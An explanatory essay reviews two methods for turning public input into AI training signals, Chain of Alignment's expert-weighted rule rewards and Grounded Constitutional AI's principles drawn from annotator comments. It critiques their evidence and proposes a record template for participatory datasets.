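Even a principle with a fair vote behind it may not produce the results that people want. Suppose someone has to choose between two replies to a user in a health crisis. They want the user to survive, but may pick the worse advice because they don't know any medicine. Their label then mixes what they want with a mistaken prediction. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, propose asking the public about goals and leaving the predictions to experts. They tried this on three kinds of mental health conversation:

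1. About 300 Americans discussed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values in a collective dialogue. GPT-4 turned statements with enough support in every demographic group into draft objectives.
2. Seven mental health experts edited the drafts.
3. About 300 people voted on the edited versions. An objective survived if more than 75% of voters supported it overall, and more than 66% did in the least supportive demographic group.
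4. Experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of conversation, with help from GPT-4, and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.
5. GPT-4o scored how well a reply followed each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it).

For instance, one objective was that the user "avoids impulsive actions", and a matching rule told the chatbot not to give unrequested advice on personal decisions. A rule's weight is the share of experts who think it helps an objective minus the share who think it hurts, averaged over the objectives. The reward for a reply is then:

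Reward = Σ (score on rule × weight of rule) / Σ (weight of rule)

Suppose one rule, with a weight of 0.6, requires a reply to acknowledge the user's distress, and another, with a weight of 0.2, is about giving practical detail. A reply that follows the first rule but breaks the second gets a reward of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

Between 96% and 98% of the public supported the final sets of objectives, and support was at least 92% in every demographic group. To test the rewards, experts rated 65 replies for how well they served the objectives. The rewards had a correlation of 0.84 with these ratings and ranked a reply that experts considered good above one they considered bad about 96% of the time. Removing the weights lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.83.

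Konya and colleagues conclude that the reward approximates alignment with what the public wants. The evidence for each step is good, but nobody tested the steps together. The public never saw the rules or judged any of the 65 replies. People might want users to avoid impulsive actions and still want a chatbot to say "please don't drive tonight" without being asked. The researchers also didn't train a model on the reward, and training tends to expose flaws that a test on ready-made replies won't.

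Averaging could cause one such flaw. With ten rules of equal weight, a reply that follows nine and breaks the tenth scores 0.8, even if the tenth is about suicide. Developers could choose a few rules and reject any reply that breaks one of them, whatever its average.

### Grounded Constitutional AI: principles from people's reasons

In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell and colleagues start from data that many developers already have. Earlier researchers had tried to infer principles from preference labels alone, a method they called Inverse Constitutional AI, but a label can have many explanations. For example, an annotator preferred the longer of two polite replies to a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The annotator's written reason was that the shorter reply sounded dismissive, whereas the label alone would suggest a preference for detail.

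Grounded Constitutional AI uses comments from HelpSteer2, where annotators explained their preferences between replies, and from the PRISM survey, where people described in general terms how AI should behave. A language model rewrites each comment as one or more principles, software groups similar principles, and the language model summarises the most central ones in each group. The software then ranks the summaries and takes the top five from each source.

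Ranking the principles is the weakest step. For principles from HelpSteer2, the score is the number of preferences a principle predicts correctly, divided by nine plus the number it is relevant to. A principle that gets 80 out of 100 right scores 0.73, and one that gets nine out of ten right scores 0.47. Adding nine avoids rewarding lucky guesses, but it also lowers the scores of principles for rare situations, which may include the most dangerous situations.

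Principles from PRISM rank higher when the comments in their group are more alike, and the researchers call this similarity a "soft proxy for consensus". But a principle from five people who all write "AI should be honest" would rank above one from 100 people who each describe privacy in their own words. The score measures similar wording rather than support, so it can't replace a count of the people who expressed each principle.

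In a survey, 51 people compared the resulting constitution with an older one from Inverse Constitutional AI. For personal use, 41 preferred the new constitution and ten preferred the old one. For governing AI in the US, 40 preferred the new one and ten preferred the old one, with one tie. Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, without seeing the full lists. In those ratings, the new constitution had no advantage, and the old one's principles scored slightly higher on fairness (4.33 to 4.08 out of 5).

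Bell and colleagues infer that the quality of a constitution depends on more than the quality of each principle. That is plausible, since all ten of the old principles concerned style or helpfulness, and a reader can see what is missing only from the whole list. But the new constitution also drew on PRISM, which the old one didn't, so the survey can't show how much people's reasons contributed. A fairer test would compare only the five principles from HelpSteer2 with five from the older method.

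The researchers also trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, one on each constitution. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (62.4% and 62.1%) and on a test of social bias. But when given 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, the model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its replies, compared with 37% for the model trained on the old one. Part of this gap could be due to chance, since only one model was trained on each constitution, and the people who coded the replies may have known which model wrote each one.

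### Where experts and developers regain control

Both methods start with public input, but others make many of the later decisions. In Chain of Alignment, experts edited the objectives before the public voted on them. They also wrote the rules and rated the test replies. The researchers chose the cut-offs of 75% and 66%, which they admit are "somewhat arbitrary". In Grounded Constitutional AI, a language model wrote almost all of the text, but the researchers set the number of principles at ten, with half from each source, and decided how similar two comments had to be to count as one.

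This discretion is easiest to justify where the public lacks knowledge. Most people can say that a chatbot should keep a suicidal user safe, but few know what it should say to make that more likely. Disagreement about methods can also hide agreement about aims. Konya and colleagues think this may explain why their objectives won more support than an earlier set of guidelines, which 76% of the public had backed. Editors are also useful because raw comments contradict and repeat each other, and following some of them might be illegal.

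The experiment weakly suggests that developers should ask experts the narrow question of what a rule will do, rather than whether they approve of it. A rule's usefulness for predicting good replies correlated slightly negatively with how much experts personally liked it (−0.17), and slightly positively with their judgement of whether it would help the objectives (0.23).

But rules also involve value judgments. Whether a chatbot should comment on a user's plan to leave their partner depends partly on what happens to people who get such advice, and partly on how much a machine should interfere. An expert can answer the first question, but their opinion on the second counts no more than anyone else's.

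Developers can draw on experts and still limit their discretion by returning the finished rules to the participants, with a few example replies for each. Bell and colleagues similarly describe their constitutions as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify. If participants reject a rule, the experts can explain why they think it works, and the participants can vote again. Developers should also repeat the selection with different cut-offs and publish which principles drop out.

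### The record that accompanies the dataset

Anyone who later trains on the data will need to know how people produced it. Konya and colleagues set a good example by comparing their sample with the public on traits they hadn't balanced. In their sample, 29% were more excited than concerned about AI and 19% were more concerned than excited. In a national survey, the figures were 10% and 52%. For a dataset about chatbots, this difference in attitudes matters more than a close match on age.

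The record shouldn't identify anyone. In a group of six, an age and an occupation may be enough to give someone away, so the public version can use random codes and broad categories, while an independent auditor sees the rest. This template uses an invented project with 120 participants:

| Part of the record | What to include | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Target population, invitations, acceptances, dropouts, and how the sample differs from the population | Adults in one country. 1,600 invited by lottery, 150 accepted, 120 attended. 17% were over 60, compared with 25% of adults. |
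| Format | Type of session, length, group size, how people were assigned, and the items they saw | One 60-minute video session in 20 random groups of six. Every group rated the same four replies. |
| Facilitation | Who ran the groups, their instructions and employer, and any use of a language model | Five moderators from an independent firm, assigned at random, with four groups each. No language model took part. |
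| Before-and-after ratings | Every private rating with person and group codes, missing answers, the within-group correlation, and the rule for any agreed answer | 480 ratings before and 468 after. Correlation rose from 0.02 to 0.30. An agreed answer required all six members to confirm it privately. |
| Speaking shares | Each person's share of the words, the method of measurement, and any gaps | The top speaker's share had a median of 31%. Recording failed in two groups. |
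| Unresolved disagreement | Items without agreement, the size of each side, "don't know" answers, and each side's reasons | Reply 3: 58 in favour, 50 against, 12 "don't know". Opponents thought it too blunt for a grieving user. |
| Editors' changes | Original remarks, merged and final wording, support counts, rejected principles, and who made each decision and why | 64 remarks became 18 principles. Editors rejected four and reworded two after the vote. Participants haven't approved the new wording. |
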